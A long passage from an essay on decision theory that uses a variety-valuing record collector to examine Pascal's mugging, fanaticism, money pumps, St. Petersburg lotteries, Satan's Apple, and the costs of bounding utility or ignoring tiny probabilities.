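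The same construction works for any number of states. With m equally likely states, a 1/m chance of m + 1 lives is better than one life for certain. If m is 10^20 and we multiply all the payoffs by ten, a 10^−20 chance of just over 10^21 lives is better than ten lives for certain. The additive agent started accepting the mugger's offer at almost exactly this payoff, but the argument here doesn't require assuming that anyone should maximize expected utility.

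An additive variety-valuing agent accepts both principles as long as each gamble has finitely many outcomes. It accepts stochastic dominance because it maximizes expected utility. It accepts separability because records on the distant planet add the same expected utility to both options and so cancel, but only if they are different kinds from the records at stake. If the agent counts copies wherever they are, and the planet already has three copies of a record, a copy here adds only 0.03 instead of 0.632. A collector who cares only about their own shelf can ignore the planet, but on an ethical view where near-duplicate lives add less value, the planet matters unless duplicates that are far enough away don't count.

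The agent with a million kinds also accepts both principles when the kinds are separate. It avoids fanaticism only because, when the chance of winning is small enough, the argument requires a prize with more kinds than exist.

Beckstead and Thomas have a related argument. Suppose another galaxy will contain n lives with probability p, whatever we do, and will otherwise be empty. In our own galaxy, we can either create n lives with a tiny probability q, in cases where the other galaxy is empty, or create N lives with probability p, in the cases where it is not. Let N be a trillion times n, and p a trillion times q. Creating N lives looks much better, because it offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. But across both galaxies, it gives n + N lives with probability p, while the alternative gives n lives with the slightly higher probability p + q. For some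 numbers of this kind, a timid theory implies that creating N lives is no better.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, objects that separability cannot be true in general if stochastic dominance is. Suppose a coin game here and its copy on a distant planet each yield 2^n lives, with the same series of flips deciding n for both. A worse game yields 2^n − 1 lives with the same probabilities. The original game dominates the worse one, so separability implies that two original games are better than two worse ones.

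Suppose an extra coin toss links the two worse games. If it lands heads, the worse game here pays one life and the distant one pays twice what a better game pays, minus one. If it lands tails, their payouts are swapped. Each game still pays one life half the time, three lives a quarter of the time, and so on. But together they always pay exactly as much as the two better games, so the pair would have to be both worse and equally good, which is impossible.

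The contradiction arises only in games with infinitely many possible outcomes. The argument in the table assumes separability only for games with finitely many, where the principles do not conflict. Russell therefore finds that restricted versions of the principles support fanaticism, while the general versions count against it. Russell is not persuaded by the arguments for fanaticism but does not claim to know whether it is false.

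The same is true of an argument by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who supposes that the agent could find out what happens on the distant planet before choosing. If Risky is better while the agent is uncertain, it should still be better after at least one of the things the agent might learn. Once the agent knows what is on the planet, that fact should not affect the ranking either, so Risky must be better on its own.

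An additive agent with no ceiling on its total utility cannot fully satisfy both principles. Its formula assigns infinite expected utility to both pairs of coin games, so it cannot rank them. An agent with a finite list of kinds avoids this problem, because nobody can offer it a game whose prizes keep getting more valuable.

### Can the agent just believe less?

In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging," Pascal sensibly lowers his odds that the mugger will pay when the promise rises to 20,000 livres. If his credence falls quickly enough as the promises grow, the mugger cannot persuade him by promising more.

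Suppose the agent's credence in a promise of N kinds is k/N^a. The promise is then worth about kN^(1−a). When a is less than 1, a large enough promise can get the agent to give up any fixed amount. For example, with k = 10^−10 and a = 1/2, the agent gives up 10 utils once N exceeds 10^22. When a equals 1, every promise is worth about k. When a is greater than 1, larger promises are worth less than smaller ones. Probability theory doesn't settle the value of a. The probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to no more than 1, but credence in each promise can still fall more slowly than 1/N.

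The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason for a to be 1 when the stakes are lives. If one person's decision determines the fates of N people, very few of those people can be in the deciding position. The probability of being in that position should therefore be proportional to 1/N, and anyone who seems to be in it should be suspicious of that impression.

Even then, a promise to save N lives would be worth about one life whatever N was, and five dollars is a low price for a life, so the agent needs another reason to doubt the mugger. A very large penalty also makes the agent hard to convince when it should be convinced. Raising a probability of 10^−21 to even odds takes about 70 bits of evidence, as much as the results of 70 coin flips provide, and an agent could get that much. But nobody could see enough evidence to overcome a penalty of 1 in 3↑↑↑3, even if the sky opened and the mugger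 demonstrated his powers.

Hanson's reason does not apply to records. A promise of 10^21 records affects only the collector, so the collector would not have to be special among many affected people. The reason does apply if the kinds are kinds of lives, because 10^21 different lives require at least 10^21 people.

There are other reasons to doubt a promise of many records. At 140 grams each, 10^21 of them would weigh about a five-hundredth as much as the Moon. New kinds can also be harder to supply than copies, since a factory can press a million copies of one recording, but someone has to make a million different recordings. This difficulty no longer protects the collector if a machine can produce new kinds by following a short rule. Someone who can deliver a thousand can then probably deliver a million, so the collector has little reason to find the larger promise much less credible.

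*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue to test this kind of reply. Its Pascal puts the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss at 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2^x. The mugger replies that, for whatever number x he would have named, 2^x colleagues are each silently promising Pascal x days. The 2^x cancels Pascal's 1/2^x, and the expected total becomes infinite. Pascal doubts the story and divides the total by 1,000 quadrillion, but it is still infinite.

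Pascal can switch to a credence that falls exponentially, but his only reason for this is that he wants to keep his wallet, and the mugger could raise the offer again. Hiller and Hasan conclude that none of Pascal's replies so far is satisfactory. He pays if his credence has a minimum above zero or falls only as fast as the rewards rise. He is being arbitrary if he makes it fall faster after hearing each offer, or if he refuses to state a credence at all. The trick with the colleagues works on the collector only if they promise different records. If they all promise the same ones, the collector would get only copies.

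### Other muggers

In their own solution, Hiller and Hasan argue that Pascal has considered what might happen if he pays, but not what might happen if he refuses. Another stranger might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he turned the mugger down. If that is just as likely as the mugger keeping his promise, the two possibilities cancel and Pascal should keep his wallet. He does not have to ignore all small probabilities, only those balanced by an equal chance of the same outcome if he chooses differently. He should still step away from a mugger who might knock him out, since stepping away makes that less likely.

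An obvious objection is that the mugger, unlike the imaginary stranger, has made a promise. Hiller and Hasan reply that someone with such powers would have little need for a wallet, so the mugger's request for one is evidence that he doesn't have them.

However, the two possibilities have to match very closely. Let p be the chance of receiving N new kinds after paying and p′ the chance of receiving them after refusing. The agent should pay 10 utils if (p − p′)N is greater than 10. With p = 10^−20 and N = 10^100, refusing is right only if p exceeds p′ by no more than 10^−99. So unless p′ is larger, the two chances must agree to about 79 significant figures. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that even the slightest imbalance would dominate the decision. Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal has no reason to favour either side, which is plausible, but that isn't quite a reason to believe that the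 chances agree to 79 figures.

For magical promises, this reply works about as well for kinds as it does for lives, because a being that could give records to people who pay could also give them to people who refuse. It works less well for ordinary offers. Suppose a music service has a 1% chance of delivering 10,000 new recordings to anyone who pays a fee worth 10 utils. People who decline don't have a matching chance of getting 10,000 recordings from a stranger, so nothing offsets the value of the offer. It is worth up to 100 utils, and the collector should probably take it. Sellers of variety can make such offers every day, whereas a stranger can seldom make a comparable offer of thousands of lives without claiming unusual powers. The collector has to judge the sellers' offers on the evidence.

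### Threats against what the agent has

Threats are usually weaker than promises against an agent like the collector, because the collector can lose only what they already own. Someone with one copy each of 1,000 different records has a utility of 632. If a mugger threatens to destroy them all and has a 10^−20 chance of doing so, preventing this is worth about 6 × 10^−18 utils. For the collector to give up 10 utils at those odds, the records would have to be worth more than 10^21 utils.

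More believable threats still work. If there is a 1% chance that someone will burn the whole collection, the expected loss is 6.32, so the collector would give up as many as ten records to prevent it. Duplicates provide some insurance, since a collector who keeps a second copy of every record in another building loses 0.233 per record in the fire instead of 0.632.

The mugger in Yudkowsky's threat would create the victims in order to kill them. The collector loses nothing when someone makes a new record and destroys it, but the threat would trouble an agent that counts suffering as bad, because the mugger can threaten to create harms without limit. Diminishing returns within each kind of harm would not prevent this if every new kind of harm made things worse. Beckstead and Thomas also find it especially implausible that there is a limit to how bad things can get, since additional years of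 a bad life do not seem to become less bad.

Even the collector has more to lose if the collection may grow. Suppose the collector thinks it has a 1% chance of eventually acquiring 10^30 kinds of record, each worth 1 util. Its expected future utility is then at least 10^28, so a threat to cut off the supply that has a 10^−20 chance of being carried out lowers its expected utility by at least 10^8. The collector would therefore give the mugger 10 utils to protect its chance of acquiring records it has never owned.

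## Can a series of trades leave such an agent worse off for certain?

A collector tires of record A and pays a dealer to swap it for B, then tires of B and pays to swap it for C, then tires of C and pays to get A back. The collector now has A again but less money, like the professor who paid the dean three times for the original job offer. It seems that a dealer could keep making money from such a person by repeating these trades.

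But the professor gained nothing from holding each contract for a few seconds, while the collector listened to the records. To see whether the fees were worth paying, let x count hearings of a record instead of copies. The first hearing of any record then adds 0.632 to the collector's utility, the second 0.233 and the third 0.086. The collector plays one record every evening and pays a fee worth 0.1 in utility for each swap.

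| Evening | Record played | Utility of the hearing | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.632 | none |
| 2 | B | 0.632 | 0.1 |
| 3 | C | 0.632 | 0.1 |
| 4 | C | 0.233 | none |
| 5 | A | 0.233 | 0.1 |

On the fourth evening the collector keeps C, because a second hearing of A would be worth no more than a second hearing of C. By the fifth evening, C is worth 0.086, so switching to A is worth the fee. After paying three fees, the collector has A again and has gained 2.06 in total. Playing A on all five evenings would have given 0.99.

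The collector is also better off over any longer period than if they had kept A. Each evening, the record they hold has been played no more often than A would have been by then, so the evening is worth at least as much, after any fee, as another evening with A would have been.

However, the collector wasted one of the fees, because it could have had the same five hearings with only two swaps, in the order A, A, B, C, C. It overpaid because it treated each choice as if it were the last, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls myopic choice. A collector who knew the dealer's terms and planned the week would have saved 0.1, so the waste came from poor planning rather than the taste for variety.

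The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the professor makes the same mistake, and could avoid the loss by looking at the whole series of offers first. Gustafsson agrees about the dean's original scheme but describes another that works on people who plan ahead. Suppose the dean first offers to let the professor keep the full professorship for a small fee, with no further offers. If the professor declines, the dean offers the associate professorship. If the professor declines that too, the dean offers the assistant professorship, and declining this last offer means keeping the full one. The professor would take the assistant post at the last step, and so would take the associate post at the step before. The opening choice is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship minus a fee, and the professor pays, even though declining all three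 offers would have kept the full professorship for free.

This scheme works only on someone whose preferences run in a circle at a single moment, and the collector's never do. After one evening with A, it likes B and C equally, and both more than A. Its ranking changes between evenings only because it has heard something in the meantime.

This defence may seem too easy, since anyone could escape a money pump by insisting that "A after C" is different from "A". Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks it irrational to care, for its own sake, about having once had the chance to keep A for free, because that chance is gone whatever one does now. Caring whether one has already heard a record seems different, because a first hearing gives the collector something that a second does not.

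### Erasing the agent's record: a derivation

The collector is safe from exploitation only while it knows what it has already heard. The following derivation assumes that it decides by checking a log of past hearings, that its utility depends on the actual number of hearings, and that a dealer can erase the log. The dealer has one record and charges 0.5 per play.

The collector pays for the first play, which is worth 0.632. With an accurate log it would refuse a second, worth 0.233. If the dealer wipes the log, the collector pays again, and has now spent 1.0 on two hearings worth 0.865. It would have been better off never meeting the dealer. After ten plays it has spent 5 and gained just under 1. The loss after n plays is

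0.5n − (1 − e^(−n)),

which has no limit. The dealer needs only one kind of good, so a ceiling on total utility, however low, does not help.

The result depends on the assumption that forgotten hearings still count. If wiping the log also makes the record fresh again, as it might for a person who had truly forgotten the tune, then every play is worth 0.632 and the collector gains 0.132 each time. An agent that wants fresh experiences has lost nothing, but one that wants to have heard many different things over its life has lost a good deal. The designer of an artificial agent has to decide which kind it is, and some designers deliberately clear a learning program's history of what it has encountered at the start of every episode.

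Gustafsson would not call this scheme a money pump if the dealer wipes the log secretly, because the dealer then relies on knowledge the collector lacks. A collector who knows about the wiping can simply distrust an empty log and refuse to buy.

Knowing about the erasure does not always protect an agent from a certain loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a game with two lottery tickets, A and B, whose values the organisers have already drawn in secret. The odds are set so that, whatever one ticket is worth, the other is worth more on average. In round one the player learns, for example, that A is worth $4. B is then worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, or $4.57 on average, so the player pays a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. The organisers then erase the player's memory of A's value,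 reveal that B is worth $8, and offer the value of A minus the value of B for another cent. A is now worth $9.14 on average, so the player pays again. The two exchanges cancel out, leaving the player with a two-cent loss that was predictable before the game began.

Odds like these are possible only if each ticket has an infinite expected value. A player whose utility has a limit could not face such odds when the payoffs are measured in utility.

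### A set of good bets that always loses

An agent with unbounded utility can be exploited even if its memory is perfect. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee constructed an infinite set of bets that such an agent should accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky's essay *Trust in Bayes* gives a version in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the payoffs depend on the number of tosses. The table shows these payoffs as numbers of different records. Every record is new to the collector when it wins it, so each is worth the same 0.632.

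| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 2 | | −4 | +9 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 3 | | | −10 | +21 | 0.0625 |
| All bets, including later ones | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

Bet 1 loses one record with probability 1/2 and wins three with probability 1/4, so it gains a quarter of a record on average. Bet 2 loses four with probability 1/4 and wins nine with probability 1/8. Each later bet roughly doubles the stakes and is also favourable. If the first tails comes on the first toss, bet 1 loses one record and the other bets neither win nor lose. If it comes later, one bet wins and the next loses one record more than the previous bet won. Either way, the collector who takes every bet loses one record overall.

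The collector can make these bets even though it can lose only records it owns. Each loss after the first comes on the same toss as the previous bet's win, so the winnings cover all but one record of the loss.

McGee's scheme fails if the prizes are copies of a single title, because the collector declines bet 1. Three copies are worth 0.950, so the bet has an expected utility of 0.25 × 0.950 − 0.5 × 0.632, or about −0.08.

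Yudkowsky denies that an agent with unbounded utility has to accept the whole set. The first n bets have an expected gain of 0.5 − 0.5/2^n, so any finite number of them is worth accepting. The infinite set is worth −1, which is not the limit of those values, so he sees no reason why the right decision about the infinite set should be the limit of the right decisions about the finite ones. He thinks the agent should accept some large number of bets and stop, although there is no best number. A commenter objected that this gives up the rule under discussion, which was to choose by expected value one bet at a time. That seems right, but perhaps the agent should give up that rule.

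### Swapping one lottery ticket for another

McGee's argument needs infinitely many bets, but *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a certain loss that takes only two decisions. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game whose result she does not know. A stranger in Long Beach offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game with the same prizes, and to add $100. The ride there costs Lin $50, less than the $100 she would gain, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have lost the $50 whatever the stranger's ticket had paid.

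A ticket is worth more than any prize it can win, and this is also true in the collector's game, where the prizes are unheard records. Suppose the collector owns 1,000 different records and one ticket for that game. The ticket wins 16 records, and a dealer offers a new ticket in exchange for those 16 and 100 more from the collector's shelf. The collector accepts because the new ticket has infinite expected utility, and it would accept whatever the first ticket had won. After ten such exchanges, the collector has lost all 1,000 records and holds one unplayed ticket, as it did at the start.

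This derivation assumes that the collector is additive, has no total ceiling, trusts the dealer completely, and doesn't look ahead. Russell and Isaacs have a variant for people who do look ahead. In the collector's terms, the dealer is coming to announce what the ticket has won and will then offer a fresh ticket in exchange for the winnings plus 100 records. He will stay away if the collector gives him 50 records. The collector foresees that it would accept the swap after any announcement. Before the announcement, a fresh ticket minus 100 records looks worse to it than its own ticket minus 50, so it gives him the 50 records. It could instead have let him come, refused the swap, and kept its winnings without giving up any records.

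A collector like this pays to avoid information. It would also ignore advice to swap from a friend who shares its tastes and can see the result. Russell and Isaacs trace all this to one principle: if an option is better given every possible answer to a question, it should also be better before anyone knows the answer. Ticket B is better given any result for ticket A, and ticket A is better given any result for ticket B, so the principle would make each ticket better than the other, which is impossible.

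Most decision theorists accept the principle for questions with finitely many answers, partly because people who violate it can be led into needless losses. Russell and Isaacs argue that the same reasons apply when there are infinitely many answers. They show that the extended principle rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. For a collector who values all records equally, prizes of one new record, two, four, eight and so on form such a series. A collector who weights successive records 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is also vulnerable, though each prize must then contain roughly the square of the previous number of records. A collector is safe if the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, or if the list of records is finite.

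One might try to keep unbounded utility and avoid sure losses by changing how the agent values the tickets, but this also has a drawback. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* that if an agent's valuations are coherent and it gives St. Petersburg gambles infinite value, it cannot always be indifferent between two gambles with the same prizes and the same odds.

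### Satan's Apple

A cap on utility stops McGee's bets and the ticket exchange, but it does not remove every problem with infinitely many choices. In a story by Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take and eat as many as she likes, but God expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Eve cares most about staying and next about eating as much apple as possible.

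Satan asks Eve to consider piece 1 alone. If she takes finitely many of the other pieces, she can also take piece 1 and stay in the Garden with more apple. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave whether or not she takes piece 1, so she is still better off with it. Either way, she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

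Her utility can be bounded. If the Garden is worth 10 to her and the whole apple 1, her utility can never exceed 11. The collector with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, whose total utility never exceeds 2, would face the same choice if a shop offered it an endless catalogue, one free record at a time, and banned for life anyone who took infinitely many.

*Trust in Bayes* gives an even simpler case. An agent whose utility cannot exceed 1 has something worth 0.50 and can exchange it for something worth 0.75 tomorrow, then exchange that for something worth 0.875 the next day, and so on. If it accepts every exchange, it never gets anything.

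Arntzenius and colleagues think Satan's argument is invalid if Eve decides about all the pieces at once. Suppose someone is choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and the green trousers go better than any others with every possible shirt and pair of shoes. The best outfit must include the green trousers, so the person should wear them. But Eve has no best selection, since she can always improve a finite one by adding a piece. Even though each piece is worth taking, it doesn't follow that she should take them all.

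If Eve decides about the pieces one at a time, the outcome depends on whether she can bind herself. She could commit to taking only the first million pieces, and then she would keep the Garden. But the commitment has to be extremely firm. The philosopher James Dreier pointed out that if she has even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, she will almost surely take infinitely many.

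Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve cannot bind herself and is certain that none of her choices will affect later ones, she should take every piece. They consider losing the Garden a misfortune, not a failure of rationality. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence of standard decision theory, holding that a disaster can still count against a decision rule even if it strikes only people who cannot bind themselves.

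Gustafsson also disagrees. In his version, someone offers an agent more and more money in an endless series of trades, and the agent can stop and keep its winnings by declining any offer. If it never declines, it has to return everything and pay a penalty. If rationality required the agent to accept every offer, the agent would foresee the penalty at the first offer and see that declining was better. Rationality would then require it to decline, so rationality can't require it to accept every offer.

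The argument seems sound for this game, but it is less clear that it helps Eve. Gustafsson's agent ends the game by declining, whereas Eve can refuse piece 1 and still take all the others. Gustafsson also admits that his agent has trouble deciding when to stop, because any stopping point is arbitrary and the next offer is always better. He suggests that an agent able to randomize could decline each offer with some tiny probability. It would then be certain to stop eventually, as long as it acted on the random results.

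*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014), by the philosophers Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek, argues that money-pump arguments are invalid if binding and similar remedies fail, because Eve is open to a money pump even though her preferences have no obvious defect. Being open to a pump would then no longer show that anything was wrong with the collector.

### Is the agent at fault?

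No mortal will ever be offered infinitely many bets. McGee granted this in a passage that *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes, but he thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices to make. One can reasonably be less troubled by this than McGee was. Pointing out that no one faces infinitely many choices answers his example and the one about Satan, but not Russell and Isaacs's examples, in which each agent makes one or two choices. Those examples instead require a single lottery with infinitely many possible prizes.

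Some theories of rational choice leave such lotteries out. The best-known justification for maximizing expected utility is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains that this theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, so it allows utility to be unbounded. Utility has to be bounded only if the agent must also maximize expected utility over infinite lotteries. The axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage do imply a bound. In the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, utility can be unbounded because the agent considers only gambles already in its picture of the world, and nobody can add a St. Petersburg game at will.

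The problem, then, may lie in the lottery. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compares McGee's bets to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + …, which can be grouped into an endless series of +1s or of −1s. The sum has no defined value, but nobody concludes from this that there must be a largest whole number. Some gambles may also have no defined value.

Another commenter points out that unbounded utility does little harm if large outcomes are improbable enough. If each planet is worth 1 and the chance that the universe has exactly n planets is 1/2^n, utility has no limit but its expected value is only 2. The essay's author finds such probabilities strange because they make large numbers so unlikely. A collector could use them for records, but would have to apply them to every promise, including a dealer's promise that a St. Petersburg ticket is genuine.

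### A long but finite list of kinds

If the list of kinds is finite, every lottery has a finite expected utility and so a fair price. Finitely many trades then cannot lead an agent into a certain loss if it remembers what it has had, knows which offers are coming and plans ahead. Such an agent can always plan to refuse every offer, and it never chooses a plan with lower expected utility than refusing.

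In the ticket exchange, if only a million records exist and the ticket pays 2^n of them up to that maximum, the ticket is worth about 21 records. A collector whose ticket has paid 16 would give those back and add up to four more for a fresh ticket, which is a fair bet. If the ticket pays 32, the collector keeps them and the exchanges stop. Even with the 3.8 × 10^21 melodies of twenty notes, a list long enough to make Pascal's mugger dangerous, the dealer could gain little. The ticket would be worth only about 73 melodies, because its value rises by just one each time the number of kinds doubles.

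McGee's bets become an ordinary long shot. With a million records, a bookmaker can offer only the first 18 bets, because bet 19 would need a prize of more than 1.5 million. A collector who takes all 18 has a 99.9996% chance of losing one record and a 1 in 524,288 chance of winning 786,429. With the melodies, the bookmaker can offer 70 bets, and the chance of winning falls to about 1 in 2.4 × 10^21.

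In either case the bookmaker is no longer certain to profit, and if he is honest he loses half a record on average. If he cannot deliver the big prize, he still gains one record almost every time and rarely has to default, so the offer is a small Pascal's mugging. The collector should accept only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the bookmaker would deliver the prize.

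## What do caps on utility and ignoring tiny chances fix, and at what cost?

Pascal's mugging, McGee's bets and the ticket exchange all rely on small chances of prizes that keep getting more valuable. A designer can therefore limit how much the agent values any prize, or make the agent ignore small chances. A third option is to leave the agent's values unchanged and have it refuse to pay muggers.

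### Two ways to cap the total

Let V be the sum of the utilities of the separate kinds, which has so far been the agent's total utility. One way to cap the total is to pass V through a bounded function, such as

U = 100(1 − e^(−V/100)).

A small collection keeps almost all its value, since one copy each of ten records gives V = 6.32 and U = 6.12. But U never reaches 100, so a promise with a 10^−20 chance of being kept is worth at most 100 × 10^−20 = 10^−18, however many kinds it includes. To a collector who starts with no records, a St. Petersburg ticket that pays 2^n unheard records is worth about as much as seven or eight records. If the ticket has won 16 records, the collector keeps them and the exchanges stop. The collector also declines McGee's third bet and every later one.

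The other way to cap utility is to give later kinds shrinking weights. If the first kind can contribute at most 1 and each later kind 1% less than the one before, the weights add up to 100, so the mugger's promise is again worth at most 10^−18. Neither cap helps Eve with Satan's Apple, since her utility was already bounded.

Some philosophers want to cap utility for reasons unrelated to muggers. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Petra Kosonen (2022) derives a cap from an axiom called Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the axiom requires that a gamble between A and C be worse than B when the chance of A is small enough. An uncapped collector violates this when A is a St. Petersburg ticket, though that matters only if the axiom should apply to lotteries with infinitely many prizes.

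*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies more on introspection. When its author tries to improve an imagined utopia, each change seems to help less than the last. An agent that only counted paper clips would never notice this, since it could always add more. A commenter replies that someone approaching their maximum utility would care less and less about each new thing, until they were too jaded to care at all. This objection matters more for an agent that values variety than for most, because its undiminished interest in new kinds of things is what distinguished it from other agents.

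### Dependence on what exists elsewhere

Suppose the agent counts kinds wherever they exist, as an ethical view might, and already counts V = 1,000. Under the bounded function, one more kind is worth about e^(−10), or 0.000045, compared with 0.995 when V = 0. If creating that kind requires giving up 0.01 utils of something the agent values separately, such as comfort, the agent will create it if no kinds exist yet, but not if it learns that a distant civilisation already has 1,000.

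Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because it seems odd for a choice about future lives to depend on how people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, counts it among the problems with avoiding fanaticism, and considers fanaticism plausible by comparison.

The size of the problem depends on the utility function. The exponential above has the CARA property, so the background doesn't change how the agent ranks gambles over new kinds alone, provided the background is either known or independent of the gambles. Other bounded functions lack this property. For example, with U = 100V/(100 + V) and an empty universe, the agent prefers 100 new kinds for certain, with a utility of 50, to an even chance of 1,000, with an expected utility of 45.5. If 1,000 kinds already exist, the certain option adds 0.76 and the gamble adds an expected 2.16, so the agent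 gambles.

Even the exponential utility function gives strange results when the background is linked to the agent's options. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone if the past was good, as it almost certainly was. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are fake. An agent with capped utility may choose the second policy, because if the past was good, utility is already close to the cap and can barely increase.

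The same thing happens with kinds. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99.9% chance that a distant civilisation with 1,000 kinds exists, and a 0.1% chance that it doesn't. Creating ten new kinds if the civilisation exists is worth 0.00043, and creating one new kind if it doesn't is worth 0.001, so the agent prefers the second option. The designer added the cap to stop the agent from chasing remote possibilities, but here it makes the agent favour the case that has a 0.1% chance.

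Fixed weights avoid much of this, because a distant civilisation then matters only if it already contains the kind in question. Forethought's draft defends its view of population ethics in a similar way. On this view, the values of two populations add exactly unless the populations contain similar experiences. MacAskill thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new if trillions of exact replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed.

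The defence works less well if the universe is infinite. A reader of Forethought's follow-up post objected that in a large and varied enough universe, every kind of experience already occurs infinitely often, so nothing anyone does can add value. The draft had acknowledged this possibility. MacAskill leans towards a version in which an extra good life in such a universe still adds an infinitesimal amount of value. The life would then count as an improvement, but any ordinary loss would outweigh it.

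### Who ranks the kinds?

A designer who chooses shrinking weights has to decide which kinds come first. Ranking them by order of arrival doesn't help, because with the weights above, any n fully supplied kinds would then be worth 100(1 − 0.99^n), which is again a bounded function of the total.

The ranking therefore has to be fixed in advance, and a kind's position in it limits how much that kind can contribute. The 1,001st kind can contribute only 0.000043, even for a collector that owns nothing else. Two collectors with identical records but different rankings would disagree about almost every trade.

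An adversary could exploit the list by buying up or threatening the kinds at the top, since the first hundred account for 63% of all the value the agent can get. It could also try to get its own product moved up, since moving a kind from position 1,001 to the front makes it more than 20,000 times as valuable to the agent. With steeper weights of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, whoever controls the first kind controls half the total value.

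Forethought's draft has a counterpart to these weights, called a cap density, and MacAskill is willing to choose it based on whether it ranks worlds plausibly. That is a reasonable way to build an ethical theory, but it is more worrying in a machine that has to trade, because other parties would benefit from influencing the judgements about which rankings are plausible.

### Caution near the ceiling

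In the devil's exchanges, a capped agent eventually refused any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas find this timidity implausible in less exotic cases too. Suppose ten billion extra years of happy life are worth almost as much to an agent as any number of extra years could be. A coin toss gives the agent those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10^80 years in exchange for one more second of misery on tails. The timid agent declines, even though heads and tails are equally likely.

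Their other example is a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. In a modified raffle, a winning draw saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%, which seems much better. The next modification changes these numbers to 100,000 and 998, and so on. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks this is no better than the original raffle must reject at least one change. If we replace lives with fully supplied kinds, an agent with U capped at 100 accepts the first change and refuses the second.

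A cap on total welfare can also lead an ethical agent to choose what is worse for everyone. Kosonen proves that a bounded utility function and total utilitarianism together violate Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else. In a simple derived example, 1,000 people can each have a welfare of 1 for certain, or one coin toss can decide whether they all have 3 or all have 0. If a person's prospects are as good as their expected welfare, the toss is better for everyone. But the certain option gives U = 99.995 and the toss gives an expected U of 50, so the agent chooses the certain option.

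Capping harms is harder to accept than capping benefits. A cap would protect an agent that counts suffering as bad from a mugger who threatens endless new kinds of suffering. But MacAskill describes an agent that thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering. The agent can do nothing or take an action that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. If the existing suffering would already bring disutility close enough to its limit, the agent takes the action, because the trillion lives would add almost no disutility. MacAskill considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his own view.

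### How high should the cap be?

A high cap has the same weakness as a long list of kinds. An agent with a cap of 100 won't give up 10 utils for even a 9% chance of unlimited new records, but one with a cap of 10^30 will do so for a 10^−28 chance. The first agent misses good opportunities, and the second is hardly safer than an agent with no cap. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* similarly argues that a cap of practical size looks like indifference to scale, while an enormous one makes no practical difference.

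This is awkward for Forethought's draft, because the high maximum that weakens the Egyptology objection also leaves the view vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. To keep ordinary choices almost independent of distant lives, MacAskill suggests that approaching the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and that near-copies lose little value until there are a great many. If each form can contribute at least as much value as one ordinary good life, the maximum is worth at least 10^24 such lives. A 10^−20 chance of reaching it from an empty world would then be worth at least 10,000 lives.

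A low cap limits how much the collector can lose to a mugger each time, but not how many times it can be mugged. If the collector thinks a mugger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, it will give up as much as 0.1 utils under a cap of 100. Kosonen notes that a mugger who keeps returning with the same offer might still take everything. Presumably the collector should trust him less after each broken promise, but a different mugger could come each time.

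### Ignoring small probabilities

The alternative is to leave utility uncapped and change how the agent treats probabilities. Making the agent pessimistic is not enough. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, an agent replaces a probability p of a prize with r(p), which might be p². A chance of 10^−20 then counts as 10^−40. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the mugger can still succeed by promising a larger prize, unless utility has a limit.

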